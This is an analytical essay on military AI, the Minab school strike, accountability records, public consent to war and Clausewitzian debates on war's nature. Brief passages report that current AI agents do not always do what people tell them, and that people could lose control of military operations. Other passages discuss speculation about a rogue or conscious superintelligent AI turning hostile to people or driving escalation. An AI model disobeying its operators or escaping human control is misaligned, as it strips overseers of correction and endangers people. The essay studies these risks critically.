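On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that can't itself advance legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they warned that a person's approval may not amount to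 control over a decision that AI has shaped. Witnesses also called for audits after attacks, because it can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to a wrongful one. The hearing couldn't establish what had happened in Minab.

On 10 November the House voted on eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, which the Republican Thomas Massie had introduced. The resolution covered military action in Iran, Yemen and Venezuela, and cited the cuts to civilian protection before the Minab strike (The Korea Times, *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth*, 2026). Members blocked the articles for now by voting 211 to 204 to send them to a committee (Hindustan Times, *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*). Eleven Democrats didn't vote, and eight more votes against the motion would have defeated it (Daily Sabah, *House thwarts bid to impeach US Defense Secretary Pete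 Hegseth*). Democrats may try again after they take control of Congress in January.

Before the vote, Hegseth said that each operation was lawful and "ordered by the Commander-in-Chief, then ordered by myself, notified to Congress", according to Outlook India's *Pete Hegseth Impeachment*. That statement identifies two politicians who ordered the operations, but it doesn't explain how a school came to be on the list of targets.

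An Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, and their families have received somewhat more information than the families in Minab. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that in mid-November a general briefed at least three of the families on the army's investigation and took questions, in one case for about three hours. The army hasn't published that report either, and several relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. Families in Minab can't vote in American elections or easily testify in Washington, so they depend on others to ask questions on their behalf.

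### What voters and legislators need to know

In March more than 40 senators wrote to Hegseth to ask whether American forces had struck the school, what they had meant to hit, whether they had used AI in targeting, and whether they had drawn up a list of protected sites beforehand. According to Truthout, the senators didn't get the substantive answers they had demanded.

In October, sources told reporters that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the investigation report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defence bills in both chambers would compel its release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon can put off that deadline by continuing to say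 that the investigation isn't finished.

Anger about the war still helped Democrats win Congress, so voters did hold the president's party to account in a general way. But they couldn't judge the decision to fight separately from the decision to strike 1,000 targets in a day, the staff cuts or the neglected database. A government that loses an election over a war may learn to avoid unpopular wars but not to update its targeting data. To judge the specific decisions, voters would need to know who made them, what the alternatives were, and whether anything has changed since.

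In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has advised the White House on national security, describes how governments use hard-to-explain AI systems inside security agencies whose work is secret. Because the public can't see many military decisions, democracies rely on overseers such as cleared members of Congress, inspectors and government lawyers, who can demand reasons from officials behind closed doors. But these overseers can't get a proper answer if the officials themselves can't explain why the software recommended a target. Secrecy also prevents scrutiny by the outside researchers who find many of the faults in commercial AI.

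Governments do need some of this secrecy. If Maren published its description of a supply boat, Tolvia would change its boats. Maren's navy could still show the description to a few members of parliament immediately and publish it after the war. American law on covert action makes a similar compromise by requiring the president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees.

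Opacity may also be the smaller part of the problem for now. Nobody has to understand a neural network to find out who entered the Minab site into Maven, when someone last checked the entry, or why a warning from 2019 never reached the people choosing targets. The Pentagon's investigators apparently answered much of this within months, but secrecy keeps the answers from Congress and the public. If a language-model agent had weighed the evidence itself, even the investigators might have struggled to explain what happened.

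### Records that connect an attack to a decision

Good records can show that sincere memories are wrong. Members of the *Vincennes* crew reported that the approaching aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacker might, but the ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing. Without that recording, investigators might have blamed the aircraft or the radar.

For the boat off Sker, an inquiry would need at least these records:

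| Question | Record that would help to answer it |
| --- | --- |
| What did the cabinet want that night, and what had it forbidden? | Dated orders and rules of engagement, with every change |
| Who decided what counts as a supply boat? | Each version of the description, with the name of the person who approved it |
| How sure did the software have to be before it fired? | Software version, confidence threshold, and limits on area and time |
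| What information did it use, and how old was that information? | Sensor data and database entries with their dates |
| What did the approving officer see? | A copy of the screen, the time spent on it, and any doubts or changes |
| Could anyone have stopped the attack? | Messages in both directions, and the times when the link was down |

These records need a shared reference number so that an investigator can trace an attack back to the cabinet's order. Otherwise a crucial note can sit in a separate system, as the analyst's note about Minab did. Blycha and colleagues identify a related weakness in commercial AI agents. Current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether whoever authorized it had the right to do so. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its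 authority whenever it acts.

Maren's navy should also keep a working copy of the software. Investigators could then replay the night's events with one fact changed. If the drone still fires when they correct an old database entry, the entry didn't cause the attack. Because a language-model agent's answers vary, investigators would have to repeat the test and compare rates. If the agent chooses the boat in 90 of 100 runs with the old entry and in 5 of 100 with the corrected one, the old entry very probably mattered. This would partly address the witnesses' concern that nobody can tell whether AI contributed.

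Record-keeping has drawbacks and limits. Officers might stop writing down their doubts if they know investigators may read them. Investigators can't recover data from a drone at the bottom of the strait, so the drone would have to transmit some of it before firing, which could reveal its position. A minister can also keep the awkward part of a decision out of the file by giving it orally. Maren's parliament could limit this by making an order invalid until someone enters it in a log outside the ministry's control, with exceptions for emergencies.

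Suppose the log shows that the cabinet renewed the patrol at ten in the evening, Ostrand's offer reached the foreign ministry at midnight, and the drone sank the boat at two. The officer on duty had a working link to the drone but didn't know about the offer, and the two officials who did know couldn't see the list of targets. A prosecutor would find no crime, but a member of parliament could still ask the prime minister why she had kept the blockade running all night with nobody in a position to connect the offer to the targets.

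## Cost, public consent and whether machine war is still political

A member of Maren's parliament might also ask whether safe passage is still worth the blockade. Clausewitz argued that the value of the political end should determine how much a country sacrifices for it, and for how long. "Once the expenditure of effort exceeds the value of the political object", the government should give up that end and make peace.

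Because a cabinet can't bring back dead sailors by stopping, it makes more sense to apply the rule to future losses, even though its literal wording covers everything a country has spent so far. If another month of fighting would bring losses of *C* and has a chance *m* of producing a treaty worth *V*, the month is worth fighting when *m* × *V* is greater than *C*.

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens whose consent is needed for a war will hesitate, because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. He thought a monarch, who would give up none of his own comforts, could start one lightly. When machines do the fighting, voters are closer to the monarch's position. They don't have to fight, but they still have to pay for the war and repair the damage.

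### How a war's cost reaches voters

The clearest signal is the number of soldiers killed. The political scientist John Mueller found that during the Korean and Vietnam wars, American support fell by about 15 percentage points each time the number of American casualties grew tenfold. On that pattern, a war that stopped at 100 casualties would keep about 30 points more support than one that reached 10,000. Two wars are too few to establish a general rule, and Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later found that Americans tolerate deaths much better when they expect to win.

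Conscription brings the risk to families who would otherwise have no contact with the war. In survey experiments, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a war fought with a draft, mainly because of self-interest. The Vietnam draft lottery assigned the risk by date of birth, which allowed Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker to compare young men with different lottery numbers. Those whose numbers made a call-up likely turned more strongly against the war.

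Taxes spread the cost of a war more widely. In experiments in the United States and Britain, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people supported a war less when a new tax would pay for it than when the government would borrow the money. The United States paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq largely by borrowing.

Machines weaken the first two signals most. They can also weaken a government's duty to ask for consent. A 1973 American law requires the president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. When the air campaign in Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the law didn't apply, partly because there were no sustained exchanges of fire and no American troops on the ground.

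A rough calculation for Maren shows what can go wrong. Suppose the treaty is worth 600 to Maren and these are the monthly costs in the same unit. Voters notice their own dead and their own taxes, but not the harm to Tolvians and to sailors from Ostrand.

| | Crewed boats, paid for by taxes | Machines, paid for by taxes | Machines, paid for by borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maren's own dead | 100 | 10 | 10 |
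| Money | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Harm to people in other countries | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Full cost | 200 | 130 | 130 |
| Cost that voters notice now | 140 | 70 | 10 |
| Chance of a treaty that justifies another month, at full cost | 33% | 22% | 22% |
| The same chance, as voters see it | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The fall from 33 to 22 per cent is an improvement, because the war has become less harmful and so a smaller chance of success can justify it. Bradley Strawser has argued that a government shouldn't order soldiers to do a dangerous job that a machine could do equally well. It would be perverse for Maren to put sailors in danger just to keep its voters attentive.

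The larger drop, from 22 to 2 per cent, occurs because voters don't notice most of the cost. They may therefore let the cabinet continue a blockade that has almost no chance of working. A tax that rises with war spending would make voters notice more of the cost without adding any deaths, but it wouldn't make them notice the harm abroad.

### What people say about drones and military AI

James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), varying the kind of force and the purpose of the operation. Participants were generally more willing to support drone strikes than other kinds of force, though the purpose also affected their support. This fits Kant's argument, but a person who approves of a hypothetical strike may not tolerate a long war.

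People who might live under American drones are more likely than Americans to oppose their use. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked people in 44 countries about American drone strikes, and opponents outnumbered supporters in 39. The United States was one of the few exceptions.

More recent evidence covers a wider range of machines. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report on a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, with 1,000 in each. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine:

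| | Supports a decision | Keeps a human in the loop | Acts autonomously |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for air strikes | Suggest ways to attack during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

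In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect more principled opposition to an offensive one.

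Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who scored one point higher on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society rated its military uses 0.45 points higher, other things being equal. A one-point increase in hawkishness was associated with a rating 0.17 points higher. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were about as supportive overall as those who didn't, but less supportive of the autonomous lethal system. Oddly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that some may fear falling behind an enemy that has AI, but a survey at a single point in time can't confirm this.

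These results do not measure willingness to go to war, because participants judged uses of AI, not a particular conflict. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, a month before the strike on the school in Minab, and did not survey any country that was then fighting a major war on its own soil. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who relies on public unease to keep machines under political control. People object most to a weapon that fires by itself, and more readily accept lethal decision support, the category that includes Maven. The failures before the Minab strike happened while people were still formally making the decisions.

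### Costs that machines don't remove

Machines are expensive, and an enemy can raise the cost of using them by attacking with cheaper weapons. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the drone it shoots down may cost a few tens of thousands. A government that fights mainly with machines could therefore run out of money or factory capacity before the public loses patience. Voters may also notice when hospitals or schools lose funding to the war.

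An enemy who can't reach the operators will look for other people to hit. An Iranian drone killed six American reservists in Kuwait on the second day of a war in which the United States struck mainly from a distance. In Ukraine, both armies use enormous numbers of drones, and both have lost very many soldiers, a large share of them to drones. Replacing a pilot with a machine protects the pilot, but when both sides have cheap machines, the front can become more dangerous for everyone who still has to be there.

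Machines can't replace civilians. If Maren's unmanned blockade goes on for a year, families on Sker go hungry just as they would if sailors enforced it. Their suffering can affect voters in Maren through news reports, refugees or shame, but less strongly than a funeral in the next street would. Still, the president's party lost votes because of the war with Iran, so heavy use of AI and few deaths among a country's own soldiers don't guarantee public indifference.

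Losing a machine instead of a crew can also make it easier for leaders to avoid war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth over $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, saying it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". In Erik Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames, players also retaliated less severely for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. Leaders with drones may therefore start more confrontations and find it easier to back out of them.

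### Passion, chance and policy

Military writers often distinguish the character of war, which is how people fight at a given time, from its nature, which is what makes it war. They usually describe its nature using Clausewitz's trinity of passion, chance and policy. By passion he meant violence, hatred and enmity. Chance gives commanders room to use their talent, and policy makes war an instrument of reason. He associated the three mainly with the people, the army and the government respectively. Their relative strength varies from war to war, and he compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets.

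If voters stop noticing a war, passion should influence it less. In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017), Hoffman, a former US Marine officer, traced this and other effects of autonomy through the trinity. He expected a public that sends robots to feel less attached to its armed forces and to what its government does with them. Governments might then fight more "cabinet wars" over minor interests and keep them going longer. Passion could also rise, because automated propaganda can inflame a population as well as calm it. He added that voters might come to see any decision to send people into combat as a sign that policy had failed, which would make it harder for a government to send them when it needed to.

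Hoffman expected autonomy to change the sources of chance in war more than the amount. Fatigue and fear would matter less, but machines can learn things their makers didn't intend and meet enemy machines that behave unpredictably. A commander with excellent software might make a worse mistake than one without it if the enemy has corrupted the data. On policy, he warned that leaders may start wars more readily because they expect few losses, and that the speed of attacks may force them to delegate responses in advance.

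He proposes plausible mechanisms but gives little data to show how strong they are. He also leaves out that machines lower passion mostly on the side that sends them, while people under attack may be as angry as ever. Maren's ministers, who feel little about the blockade themselves, could then badly underestimate how long Tolvia will resist.

Hoffman concluded that autonomy will change war's nature by degrees but not its essence, which is politically directed violence. He thought war would remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct wars, write the code and maintain the machines. His follow-up article, *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), goes slightly further and suggests that machine calculation may one day deserve recognition as a new element of war.

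### Could the nature of war change?

Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general and then US defence secretary, had long taught that war's nature doesn't change. In February 2018, on the flight home from a tour of Europe (AFP, *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war*, 2018), a reporter asked him whether AI altered this. He replied that somebody would still have to do something, even if only to open the garage door and let the machines out. But if war ran "completely on automatic pilot" and everyone was a spectator, he said, it would no longer serve a political purpose. The transcript, US Department of War's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C*, also records him saying that he was now questioning his original premise and didn't have the answer.

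Clausewitz claimed that policy continues during the fighting, so launching the machines for a political reason isn't enough to keep the war political. Maren's cabinet could do that and then only watch, and the machines might win the treaty. But once nobody can respond to Ostrand's offer, the war is only the effect of an earlier policy. Mattis's remark is right if "spectators" means people who can't intervene, but too strong if it means people who choose not to.

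In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Alloui-Cros (2022) had no doubt that war fought with AI would still be political. He compared AI with gunpowder and nuclear weapons, which transformed how people fight without making politics or fear matter less. AI can improve a strategist's imagination, as the program AlphaZero taught chess masters new ideas, but people still frame the problem and choose whether to follow the advice. In his view, war begins when someone refuses to submit, and a machine can neither understand that refusal nor calculate the will to keep resisting.

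His comparison with earlier weapons works for a drone with a stored target description. It is less convincing for an agent that interprets the cabinet's purpose, because earlier weapons could not give advice on whether to fight. He also assumed that computers do what people tell them to, which the behaviour of this year's agents has made harder to accept. And people can keep the final choice in principle but lose the knowledge or time they need to make it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2026), from the French research institute Ifri, warns that people could rapidly lose control over whole areas of military operations.

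The reply in the same magazine concerned a much more capable machine. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, agreed that existing AI left Clausewitz's theory intact, but asked what would happen if an AI became both conscious and far more intelligent than people. He took the trinity apart as follows:

- **Chance might almost disappear.** A machine with nearly perfect knowledge would adjust to events at once and suffer very little friction. Clausewitz had dismissed "war by algebra", in which the two sides compare their strength and skip the battle, because passion makes it impossible. Two purely rational commanders might manage it.
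- **Policy might lose influence after the first shot.** Here Compagnoni worried most about a superintelligent machine that isn't conscious. People could program political limits into it, but each side's fear of a relentless attack might drive both into escalation.
- **Passion might survive.** A conscious machine that valued itself highly could live in constant fear of people and become hostile to them.

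The argument about chance does not account for clever opponents on both sides. Suppose Maren can send a convoy through the north or the south channel, and Tolvia can watch only one. If Maren follows any pattern, Tolvia can exploit it, so the best plan for each side is to toss a coin. Tolvia then catches the convoy half the time, however intelligent the machines are. Compagnoni himself accepted that perfect knowledge is impossible, because small errors in describing a complex situation can grow into large ones.

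His point about purpose is stronger. He wrote that if an AI with no freely chosen purpose went rogue and killed people, this would be an "unnatural disaster" and not a war. If machines had a society and aims of their own, they might fight wars that people couldn't understand, in the way that people don't wage war on cats. He concluded that these conflicts would have their own nature, while human war would probably continue alongside them. He and Alloui-Cros therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on whether a machine could ever have political ends of its own, which Clausewitz's work can't settle.

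### Two fleets with nobody on board

Alloui-Cros also considered whether AI might make war obsolete. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars begin when governments disagree about their relative strength, so better predictions should prevent some of them. But cheap machines make war more likely, as a model by the political scientist James Fearon shows.

Suppose Maren and Tolvia are dividing shipping rights worth 100, and the winner of a war would take them all. Tolvia thinks Maren has a 60 per cent chance of winning, while Maren puts it at 70 per cent. If war would cost each side 15, Maren will accept any share above 70 − 15 = 55. Tolvia expects 40 − 15 = 25 from fighting, so it will concede up to 75, and both sides would accept a deal that gives Maren between 55 and 75. If machines reduce the cost to 3 each, Maren wants at least 67 and Tolvia will concede at most 63. No deal satisfies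 both, so the same disagreement now leads to war. Better forecasts could bring the two estimates together, but each government has reason to hide the facts that an accurate forecast would need.

Now suppose both countries send only unmanned boats, to an empty part of the strait where nobody can get hurt. Maren's boats sink all of Tolvia's. Tolvia has lost some money and no people, so it isn't obvious why its government should sign a treaty it refused the day before.

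Tolvia may sign because Maren's surviving boats can now starve Sker or shell a port, and Tolvia has nothing left to stop them. In that case the battle was plainly part of a war, and people were at risk all along from what could follow it, though not from the fighting itself. Clausewitz compared battle to cash payment in commerce, where most trade runs on credit, but credit works because someone can eventually demand the cash. Similarly, Maren's threat can work without an attack because its boats could carry one out.

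Tolvia might also give in because a new fleet would cost more than the shipping rights are worth. This would still be organised violence for a political end, and the rule on cost and value would still apply, with the cost counted in money. Passion would be faint, and the richer country would have a large advantage.

The remaining possibility is that both governments promised beforehand to accept the result. Herodotus describes how Sparta and Argos agreed in the sixth century BC to settle a dispute over a border district by having 300 men from each side fight while the armies went home. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives hurried home to announce their victory, while the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Both cities claimed to have won, and their full armies then fought.

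Compagnoni imagines a version with no battle, in which two machine commanders calculate the likely result and each destroys its own forces to match. The loser would have even less reason to comply, since it could keep its boats and say the calculation was wrong. Alloui-Cros discusses an episode of Star Trek in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then kill the citizens it marks as dead. The deaths give the result real consequences, but the method is so tidy that neither planet has found a reason to stop in 500 years.

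A contest in which the defeated side has nothing to fear and little to lose is closer to arbitration than to war, and it lasts only while both governments prefer to keep their promise. If Tolvia cares enough about the strait to break its promise, it won't achieve much by sinking more of Maren's uncrewed boats. It would probably fire its next missiles at the grain ships, which have crews.
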